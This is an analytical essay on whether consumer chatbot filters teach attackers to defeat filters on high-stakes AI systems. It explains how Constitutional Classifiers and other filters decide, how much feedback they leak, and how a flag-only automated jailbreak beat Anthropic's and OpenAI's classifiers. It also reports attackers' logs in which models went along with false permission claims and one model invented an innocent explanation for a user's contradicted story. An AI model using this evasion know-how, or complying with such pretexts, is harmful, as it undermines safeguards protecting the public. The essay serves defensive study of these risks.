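# Do consumer AI safety filters teach attackers to defeat the same filters where the stakes are high?

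## The claim and the systems it is about

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public use safety filters. A safety filter is any mechanism that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it around the model. Almost anyone can test these filters by opening a free or cheap account, sending a request, seeing whether it goes through, then changing the wording and trying again.

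Suppose someone wants help that chatbots normally refuse to give. Over a few evenings, they try thirty rewordings of the request on an inexpensive public chatbot and find two that work. Some months later, they try those two on another system, which has filters of the same design and enough knowledge of biology to be of real use to someone building a weapon. If either wording works there, they will have used the public chatbot to learn how to get past the filters of a far more dangerous system.

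The first half of that story has happened in government tests. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in November 2026, covers covert tests of common AI platforms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026), a news summary, the agency's testers got attack plans it judged feasible out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four chatbots refused at first, so the testers got the plans by persisting. Whether the same persistence would work against a better guarded system is a separate and harder question.

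### How a request passes through the filters

Developers usually stack several filters. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built one such stack to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and describes it in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

One layer is the model's refusal behaviour, its trained tendency to decline certain requests. The user gets an ordinary reply that declines the request. The other layers are outside the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If an input classifier blocks a request, the user gets no answer. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, so the user may see a few sentences before it stops.

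The stop looks different in different products. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for users of a 2025 model, explains that a blocked message produces an error notice. It also lists the kinds of harmless content that tend to set off false alarms, and suggests rephrasing, adding context or switching to an older model with different safety measures. This is sensible advice for a biology student whose homework got blocked, but it is unavoidably available to everyone else too. For developers who build on Claude through its programming interface, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents a more structured reply that ends with the label "refusal", a category such as "cyber" and a one-line explanation. The model's own refusals arrive as plain text without this label.

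The last layer uses slower, more powerful classifiers to search logged traffic for jailbreaks that got through. These classifiers don't have to decide within a fraction of a second. Users see none of this at the time, but a wording that worked one week may stop working the next.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using a model that gets past its safety filters. Most jailbreaks are narrow or unreliable, and developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the term more strictly in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The technique must reliably get past the filters on the vast majority of questions in a given domain, and the answers must be detailed and specific. They reason that a novice who wants to make a weapon can't check the science, and so needs correct answers every time and at every step. Anthropic's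 safeguards report estimates that this would take dozens of questions over weeks or months, but concedes that someone might get a usable plan from a much shorter exchange.

A "universal" jailbreak here works across questions, but not necessarily across systems. It can get one chatbot to answer every chemistry question and fail completely on another. Transfer means that a technique works on a system other than the one where the attacker developed it, and the worry about public chatbots depends heavily on transfer.

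### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and what it should block. For example, it should allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but block instructions for purifying restricted ones. To turn the list into training data, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions and answers of both kinds. They then used software to translate, paraphrase and disguise this material in the manner of known jailbreaks, and added many harmless requests so that the classifiers would not block too much. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new data.

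The output classifier has an awkward job, because it must judge an answer that is not finished. After each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'})$$

which is the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful ($y = 1$), given the first $T'$ tokens. Once the estimate for a token passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. During training the classifier pays for its errors at every position in the text and not only at the end, which pushes it to recognise a harmful answer early. The stop also has to work in practice. In the first trials a software error let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and what looked like one tester's universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

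*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in this first design. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer, but neither had access to both. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that looked harmless without the question. The 2026 version instead uses a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes.

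Reading everything twice over with a capable classifier is expensive (about 50% more than the old pair, in the team's first implementation), so the final system works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to numbers the model computes anyway while writing, screens all traffic. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a full classifier, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two scores:

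$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic compares the second stage to passing a customer up to a manager. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would therefore have been refused, and an exchange that the second stage clears looks to the user like any other. This gives an attacker slightly less to learn from than a system that refuses every exchange its first stage flags.

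The classifiers can still be broken. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, but by May 2026 *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) had reported that a well-resourced attacker could evade the classifiers on deployed Claude models with little loss in answer quality.

### Consumer systems and high-stakes settings

A consumer system is one that members of the public can use without vetting, through an app or a cheap account. A high-stakes setting is one where a single bypass of the filters could enable grave harm, for example by giving someone help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. For weapons, Anthropic's safeguards report sets the threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy them.

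The consumer and high-stakes labels describe different things, so one product can have both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a chatbot that anyone could use, and it also ran behind the filters Anthropic reserves for models that might cross the weapons threshold. Claude Fable 5, a later model on general sale, is also both a consumer product and a high-stakes system, in its case because of hacking. Anthropic chose not to block all cybersecurity work on it, since a defender looking for holes in a program does much the same thing as an attacker, and trained its classifiers to sort requests into four categories of risk. Some high-stakes systems are not consumer products. Anthropic lets certain customers use models without the real-time classifiers after manually checking who they are and how well they protect their accounts. This is a form of tiered access, which means giving vetted users capabilities or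 looser filters that the public does not get.

An attacker who practises on one product and targets another needs a technique that transfers between them. If both are the same product, the attacker can practise on the classifier that guards the dangerous material.

But everyday practice may never reach that classifier. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked only a narrow class of CBRN information. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing something crude is working against its refusal behaviour, and probably learns almost nothing about a weapons classifier that is never triggered. The safeguards report adds that a filter interfering with few legitimate uses gives few people a reason to look for a way round it. This is likely less reassuring for hacking, where the filters cover requests much closer to ordinary paid work.

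### The argument in five premises

No one seems to have published the whole argument in one place, and its parts come from people working on different problems. The closest summary is a caveat in Anthropic's safeguards report that classifier-guarded systems were still unusual in 2025, that jailbreakers would likely adapt to them and defenders would adapt too, and that the balance between them was yet to be seen. The strongest form of the argument needs five premises.

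1. Public filters give usable feedback. Feedback is whatever an attacker can observe about a filter's decision, from a full explanation to a bare yes or no. With enough attempts even the bare yes or no may be enough, because each answer tells the attacker which wording to keep. Iteration clearly matters: in a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers, testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to get through the sixth of eight questions. That feedback came from an automatic grader, though, which scored how complete their answers were. A real attacker with no training in chemistry has no such grader, and knows only that some answer came back.

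2. The lessons accumulate and last. What one person finds, others can copy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Attackers can also save a technique. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay that compares jailbreaks to stockpiled software exploits, argues that a strategic attacker may hold a good one back until a more capable model makes it worth more. If that is right, the jailbreaks defenders observe today understate what attackers already have. The essay offers a model of the incentive and no direct evidence of a stockpile.

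3. The lessons transfer to high-stakes systems. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong it was on the first and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. This is good news for an attacker moving between close relatives. It promises less to one who moves from a lightly guarded chatbot to a system with an additional classifier around it, since the classifier is a separate obstacle that the first chatbot never presented.

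4. Defenders do not learn as fast. Every attempt on a public system also leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic's safeguards report expects that adjusting the classifiers to a newly found weakness will often take between 1 and 10 days, which is quick next to an attacker who has to start again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Their complaint is that companies often don't hear: most developers offer outside researchers no proper way to report one. The premise therefore depends less on how fast a company can retrain a classifier than on how long a working jailbreak stays out of its sight.

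5. Withholding or tiering the defences would reduce the risk at a bearable cost. A withheld defence is a filter, or information about it, that the developer keeps from public view or public testing. Some withholding happens already, as Sharma and colleagues left details out of their paper for security reasons and Anthropic published its safeguards report in redacted form. There is some experimental support for going further. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found, for systems that recognise images, that merely revealing whether a model has a defence can help an attacker. On the tiering side, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving verified users specialised knowledge while blocking it for others, and leaves open how the verification would work. The cost falls on legitimate users who can't or won't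 go through vetting, and on defenders themselves if fewer outsiders test the filters and report what they find.

Feedback, accumulation and transfer would together show only that attackers learn something useful from public filters. Those filters leave high-stakes systems worse off only if defenders also gain less from the same traffic than attackers do. Even then, someone could reject hiding the filters as a remedy if the loss of testing would do more harm than hiding them prevents.

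The effect of practicing on consumer filters also has to be compared with what attackers would do otherwise. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released its internal parameters, and experiment on it in private for as long as they like. Preventing practice on consumer filters helps only to the extent that it teaches attackers something about commercial filters that experimenting on an open-weight model does not.

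## What a filter reveals each time it answers

Someone experimenting on a commercial chatbot can't look inside it, as they could with an open-weight model, and sees only what the company sends back. Companies differ a good deal in how much they send. This matters because most attempts against a good filter fail, and an attacker improves only if a failed attempt gives some hint about what to try next.

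### From weights to silence

An attacker learns the most from having the filter itself, because anyone with a classifier's weights (its internal parameters) can calculate how a change in wording would change the result. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an open-weight classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard for other developers to use. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that people with the weights can more easily write prompts that make the classifier disregard its policy, and the reply that openness lets researchers test and improve safeguards faster. OpenAI calls the release an implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a tool it uses internally, so the public has a classifier related to the one OpenAI uses, but not that one itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the classifiers on their strongest models private.

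A confidence score is the next most useful thing to an attacker. Someone who gets blocked at 0.97 and then at 0.91 knows that the second wording came closer to passing. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a free service that returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. The sample score for violence has sixteen decimal places. Google's services return less detail. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* documents scores rounded to one decimal place, so 0.94 and 0.91 both appear as 0.9, and Google's *Safety settings* describes an interface to its Gemini models that sorts content into four levels of probability. All of these services are for developers filtering their own apps, and an ordinary ChatGPT user sees no score. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specific to biological weapons or hacking.

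A refusal with a reason, like the labelled refusals that Anthropic now sends to developers, reveals less than a score. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: hacking, biology, help with building rival AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a catch-all for other harms. In September 2025, Anthropic's interface returned only the word "refusal", with no message. The new label narrows down the subject but not the wording, since the sample explanation is only that the request could enable cyber harm. The label probably helps an attacker more by showing which classifier blocked the request, as Anthropic notes in a billing guide, because getting past a classifier is quite a different problem from getting past the model's own refusal behaviour.

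People who use the Claude app get something similar. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags certain requests, the app passes them to a less capable model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The user can then edit the message and retry it on the stronger model. Anthropic intends this openness, like the rephrasing advice on its older help page, for people whose harmless work gets blocked.

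OpenAI seems to have moved the other way, towards notices that don't explain why content was blocked. For GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI describes a notice that reads "This content can't be shown", where older versions named cybersecurity or biology as the concern. But while a second check runs, the user may see a message that the request needs additional safety checks, so they can learn that a request looked suspicious at first even if it eventually goes through. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers give no such sign. The message becomes much less informative once an account has made many risky requests, because OpenAI may then run the extra check on everything the account sends.

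Developers who use OpenAI's models for hacking-related work can get an even vaguer signal. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company monitors an organisation's traffic and may suspend access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. The organisation then gets an error code but doesn't learn which request triggered the suspension. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep can get more precise feedback than others. They can receive the same error on a single request, presumably because OpenAI has less history to judge from.

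A filter gives the least feedback when it silently changes the answer, so that the user gets a reply with no sign that a filter affected it. Anthropic did this for some requests to Claude Fable 5 and stopped in June 2026 after an outcry, as the blogger Willison recorded. Silent changes are hard to hide from a large number of users. When ChatGPT began moving sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, its users noticed, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many of them as furious. An expert can also tell a weakened answer from a good one. A silent change may be the worst outcome for a novice, who can't check the science and could mistake the weakened answer for a good one.

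### What extra detail is worth

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put numbers on the value of feedback. They treat each reply as a leak of information about whether an attack succeeds, and measure the leak in bits. If $I$ is the leak per query and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, the number of queries needed is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

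An attacker who wants to be 99% sure of success needs about 6.6 bits of information. If each answer reveals a hundredth of a bit, that takes about 660 queries, or about 66 if each reveals a tenth.

The experiments covered seven language models, with attacks that tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions or recover material it had been made to unlearn. An attacker who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each word cut this to about a hundred, and seeing its full written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. This inverse relation between the information revealed and the queries needed held closely for attacks that adjusted each attempt to the previous reply. It broke down for attacks that just kept rephrasing, which needed far more queries and benefited little from the extra information.

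These experiments tested the models' trained behaviour rather than separate classifiers, and several of the models were small, so we can infer little about a weapons classifier from the query counts, though the effect likely runs in the same direction. Anthropic already closes the channel that reveals the most of the three by blocking requests for a model's verbatim reasoning, but its stated concern is distillation, which means using the output to train a competing model.

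### Learning a filter from yes and no

Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a secret threshold. The attacker can write a request with any score they like, and sees only whether it goes through. They start at 0.5. If the filter blocks that, the threshold must be lower and they try 0.25; if it doesn't, they try 0.75. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after $n$ answers the attacker has narrowed it to

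$$\frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

of the original range. Ten answers locate the threshold to within 1/1024 of the range, and twenty to within about a millionth. Keeping the number secret hardly protected it.

Real filters weigh many things at once. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many yes-or-no answers a spammer would need against a filter like that. Their spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and every change to it makes it sell a little worse. The spammer doesn't want to map the whole filter, only to find a message that gets through and is nearly as good as the ideal one. If the filter $c$ outputs 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and $a(x)$ is the cost of sending message $x$ in place of the ideal one, the target is the cheapest message that passes:

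$$\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the filter (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, rather than doubling with each added feature).

Their main results concern linear filters, which were common for spam at the time. A linear filter gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the total and blocks the message if it is above a threshold:

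$$w \cdot x > T$$

When each feature can take any value on a scale, the spammer can get as close as they like to the smallest change that evades the filter, using polynomially many queries. Much as in the toy case, this works because the spammer can estimate each weight by repeated halving. At ten or so answers per feature, a thousand features would take about ten thousand answers.

In most spam filters, though, each feature is a word that is either present or absent, so there is no scale to halve. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a word can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But they also proved that, if all changes count equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again in polynomially many queries. Someone can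 therefore beat a filter fairly efficiently without understanding how it works.

To test this, they trained two spam filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and ran their attack a thousand times against each filter with each of three word lists. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median successful run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of these runs changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. But 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the start, because the attack found no change to the body of the message that affected the verdict.

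The theory makes several assumptions that favour the attacker. The spammer begins with one message that passes and one that doesn't, knows which features the filter uses, and can send unlimited test messages without losing the account. The theory also assumes that the filter never changes. Lowd and Meek raised this last point, and asked whether what defeats a filter today would still be useful after retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) provides part of an answer. In August 2026 the company retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Anyone who had mapped the old boundary would have had to start again, but the change mostly let more through, so a wording that already passed may well have kept passing.

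An attacker can also find the boundary without getting dangerous help. Anthropic builds in a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. In the toy case, suppose real danger begins at 0.8 and the filter blocks everything above 0.6. The attacker can find the 0.6 threshold with ten answers, but every request below it is harmless. To get dangerous help, the attacker must find a dangerous request that the filter scores too low. Repeated halving won't find one if the filter's scores are right.

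Language makes that search much harder than the spam results suggest. A modern classifier is a neural network, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so what an attacker learns about a word in one sentence may be wrong in another. The number of possible requests is also enormous, since a 23,000-word dictionary allows about $10^{87}$ strings of twenty words. And an edited request must not only get past the classifier but still be clear enough for the model to answer it well.

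The attacker also learns less from the verdicts themselves. A yes or no carries a full bit of information only if both were equally likely beforehand. If a filter blocks 999 attempts in 1,000, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, so the attacker needs nearly 90 of them to learn as much as from one evenly balanced answer. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example, a filter that lets exactly two messages through. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying practically everything. A good weapons classifier isn't that strict, but someone who sends it thirty rewordings of a plainly dangerous question may get thirty identical refusals and learn almost nothing.

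### Antivirus products as a test bench

Malware writers have relied on yes-or-no feedback for years. Antivirus software is a consumer product, so they can buy it, test a virus against it, change the virus and test again. Doing this with dozens of products is tedious, and it is risky if a product sends suspicious files to its maker. Counter-antivirus services did this testing for them, scanning each file a customer uploaded with many antivirus programs and reporting which ones detected it.

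Legitimate sites such as VirusTotal also scan files with many antivirus programs at once. Heise online's *Operation Endgame* explains that VirusTotal stores every file, so malware uploaded there becomes known to defenders. AVCheck, a counter-antivirus service, sold scans that it kept private.

On May 27, 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took AVCheck offline. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest services of its kind and says that such services abuse legal antivirus software. The authorities seized four domains in all, including sites that sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs miss it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators bought services from the sites undercover and confirmed that they were designed for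 crime. It also alleges links to known ransomware groups. Court filings summarised in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* connect one crypting site to the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations. Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

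Scan4you, an earlier counter-antivirus service, operated from at least 2009 until 2016. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* puts its price at $30 for 100,000 scans a month, or 0.03 cents a scan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one customer used it to test malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The developer of Citadel, a program that infected more than 11 million computers, built the scanner into the Citadel toolkit. Scan4you promised its customers that it would not share their files with the antivirus industry.

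So criminals will pay for feedback on consumer defences and for keeping that feedback secret from the defenders. It is less clear how much the feedback helped them. The accounts of harm come from police and prosecutors announcing a success, and they don't show how many of these attacks would have failed without the scanning services.

The comparison with chatbots is weakest on secrecy. Antivirus software runs on the customer's own machine, where a service like AVCheck can stop it from reporting back. Attempts on a hosted chatbot always leave a record with the company, so nobody can sell the secrecy that AVCheck sold. Attackers could test privately on an open-weight classifier, but that helps only if it is similar enough to the real target.

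Malware writers could also test against the same products their victims had installed, so their results didn't have to carry over to a different filter. A disguised virus still does what it did before, and its author can confirm this by running it. But disguising a question to an AI may make the answer worse or wrong, and a novice may not notice.

### An attack that needed only flags

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose red team tests AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in February 2026 an automated attack that received only "flagged" or "not flagged" in response beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's.

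Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, used a checklist of technical details to score the models' answers to difficult questions about biological misuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% without the attack. With it, the non-empty replies averaged 25.5%, and 68% when the team added basic prompting. The figure for GPT-5 was 75.6%. None of these questions had been used to develop the attack, so the result was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws.

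This is strong evidence that usable feedback doesn't require a score or a reason. Anthropic could remove every label and explanation from its refusals, and they would still provide enough feedback for an attack of this kind. The price per query was 0.05 cents for one classifier and just under 0.03 cents for the other, about what Scan4you charged for a scan. The 660,000 queries are also only about two and a half times the median for Lowd and Meek's harder spam filter. The two tasks are very different, but the size of the search space evidently provided less protection than one would expect.

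AISI sent those queries from accounts that were exempt from bans, however, so the $330 doesn't include the cost of replacing banned accounts. The attack set off a very large number of flags, which would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. AISI gives such a ban as an example of batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts.

It may also be out of date. Anthropic now charges for requests that its biology classifiers refuse before any output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. Even at a cent each, 660,000 queries would cost $6,600, which would matter more to a hobbyist than to a state.

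Expertise was the larger obstacle. Development took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist people with less skill and time, and nothing in the result suggests that such people could have carried out the attack. But whoever does it first does much of the work. Once the software exists, running it again presumably takes far less skill, and Davies and colleagues withheld their code and some details to make copying harder. They published the rest partly because they think sophisticated attackers are likely already exploring similar approaches.

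The automated attack also got past only the classifiers. Davies and colleagues still needed a jailbreak found by a person to get past the models' own refusals, and the $330 did not cover finding it. This was likely the smaller obstacle, since AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers.

According to a footnote, Constitutional Classifiers guarded both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, and the team attacked Sonnet because it was faster and cheaper. A real attacker would have had the same reason to choose it, and the savings add up across 660,000 queries. If two models share a filter, an attacker would naturally practise on the cheaper one before attacking the other. However, the Claude scores all come from Sonnet, so they don't show how well the finished attack would have worked on Opus. Shared filters may also be getting rarer, since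 Anthropic now says that it sets safeguards for each model individually.

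## How evasion techniques are collected, shared and automated

Davies and colleagues kept the code for their attack private, but many people who get past a chatbot's filters post the wording online. The second premise of the argument is that such lessons accumulate and last. Whether that is true depends largely on whether people keep specific wordings or the skill of finding new ones. A wording that worked last week is easy to copy, but the company can also block it easily once it appears in the logs. The skill of finding new wordings is harder to pass on and much harder to block.

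### Who collects jailbreaks

A lot of jailbreaking is a hobby. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore their limits, amuse themselves or get information the chatbot refused to give. The jailbreakers in the sample included 168 men and 60 women. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to have tried it, and the newest and longest-standing users were more likely to have done so than those in between.

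People who jailbreak for fun have good reason to show off the result. *Do Anything Now* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks that people had shared in the wild, and is named after the best-known early one, a role-playing prompt. Users on several platforms had discussed and refined that prompt well before academics or companies formally analysed it, according to *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025).

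Gasmi and colleagues built software that monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X for such posts, and collected 198 techniques between January and May 2025. About 43% appeared first on Discord, a chat platform where people can test ideas together in real time. The software covered only public Discord servers, so the real number is probably higher. The techniques had low success rates when the team tried them on nine commercial models, so a newcomer who copies from these communities will mostly get techniques that fail.

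The collections also change constantly. Gasmi and colleagues cite earlier research in which new variants often appeared within days of a patch, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on one jailbreak-sharing site to track how its users' favourites changed during 2023. A prompt can therefore stay online long after it stops working, so the age of a post is a poor guide to how long the jailbreak worked.

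Researchers and paid testers also collect jailbreaks, but their findings are often shared less widely. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, with confidentiality terms that cover everything a tester submits, including, at Anthropic, jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, where attackers can read the posts too. They add that the terms don't make clear whether a tester may warn a second company whose models have the same weakness. If the tester stays silent, the first company fixes the flaw but the jailbreak still works on the second company's models.

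### Whether the public is getting better at it

If ordinary users were learning from one another, their jailbreak attempts should become more elaborate over time, or at least more successful. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for this in about 2.2 million real conversations from six public collections, two of them from the hacker conference DEF CON. The study counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed ones. It then measured the complexity of a sample of about 104,000 conversations in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was.

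To compare two groups they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Take one conversation at random from each group, with complexity $X$ and $Y$. Then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

so 0 means that neither group tends to be more complex, and 1 means that the first always is. Across all comparisons the average was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Jailbreaks were, in short, about as complicated as ordinary chat.

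The jailbreaks were also no more complex at the end of the period than at the start. Only one collection covered enough time to test this. In it, users' messages changed little, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. They conclude that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks can get and that talk of an endless arms race is overstated.

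This is decent evidence against the idea that the public is steadily getting better at jailbreaking, but the study's definition of a jailbreak doesn't fit the present question well. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's words and the chatbot's as toxic. By that measure, an exchange of swearing would count, while a polite, technically worded request that obtained weapons instructions might not. Population averages can also hide a few people who have become very good at jailbreaking. Creo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and worry that researchers could develop stronger jailbreaks that lay people then copy.

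### What attackers' own logs contain

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store their users' prompts on the users' own machines. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that some attackers accidentally left these records exposed online. Talos collected many of these records and published its analysis in August 2026.

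The tricks Talos found were simple. Attackers usually claimed to have permission or to own the machine, and the model went along. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition. In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked whether what he was doing was legal, and the AI objected that the recipients had never signed up. He answered that they were old users of his own website. The AI then dropped its objection and came up with an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted him.

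The filters did sometimes hinder attackers. One attacker with little programming knowledge was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model resisted repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tool. In a set of 64 sessions from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, the AI refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, yet in other conversations a brief claim to own the site was enough. When refusals are this inconsistent, people can get what they were refused by asking again.

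The most worrying case for the second premise is Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks without human supervision. Its operators designed it so that its requests would rarely trigger a refusal, and Talos found almost no sign of resistance from the models the toolkit used over several months of campaigns. Because the evasion method is built into the software, anyone who runs the toolkit later benefits from it without learning anything about filters.

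These logs are limited evidence. Talos describes individual cases and gives no total, so readers can't calculate what share of attempts succeeded. The sample includes only people who failed to secure their own machines, and attackers who do secure theirs may use more careful methods. Some of the users may also have been telling the truth, since Talos often couldn't distinguish criminals from professionals who test systems with the owner's consent.

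Even so, judging by the logs, attackers seem to have learned little about filters because they had little need to. Claiming to have permission is an old and obvious tactic. It still works because honest security testers make the same claim, and a company that blocked everyone who made it would block many of its paying customers. Axios quotes Biasini's sympathetic remark that the models have to support such testers.

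The same trick probably works much less well for weapons. Whether hacking is legitimate often depends on permission, but instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can block them without considering the user's story. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) hints that stronger filters matter in hacking too. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and all involve the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos. This evidence is weak because Fable was on general sale for only the last part of that period and the company can report only what it detects.

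### The Russian and Boko Haram reports

Writers on AI risk often cite two examples of real jailbreaking, both of which appear in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article. The first, that Russian cybercriminals use jailbreaks, seems to be based on one Russian speaker, whom the security company Trend Micro tracks as "bandcampro". Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes how he ran a Telegram channel posing as an American patriot, and from September 2025 used a jailbroken Google Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. Talos's report includes a Russian fraudster who appears to be the same man, so the two reports probably describe a single case.

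He got Gemini to help by making the familiar claim to be an authorised security tester, which he saved so that he did not have to repeat it in each new session. His results were modest. He had about 17,000 subscribers, broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. The AI cost him almost nothing, because he rotated through 73 access keys that were probably stolen. Using other people's accounts also makes bans much less of a threat to attackers who practise on commercial systems.

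Trend Micro writes that the jailbreak switched Gemini's guardrails off completely. But Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that Gemini still refused some requests, including one for a program that would spread itself through a network. When the attacker couldn't get round a refusal, he moved on to something else.

The other example is Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria, which trains its members in jailbreaking. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy reported this in a field study published in July 2026, which HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises in detail. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025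 and early 2026.

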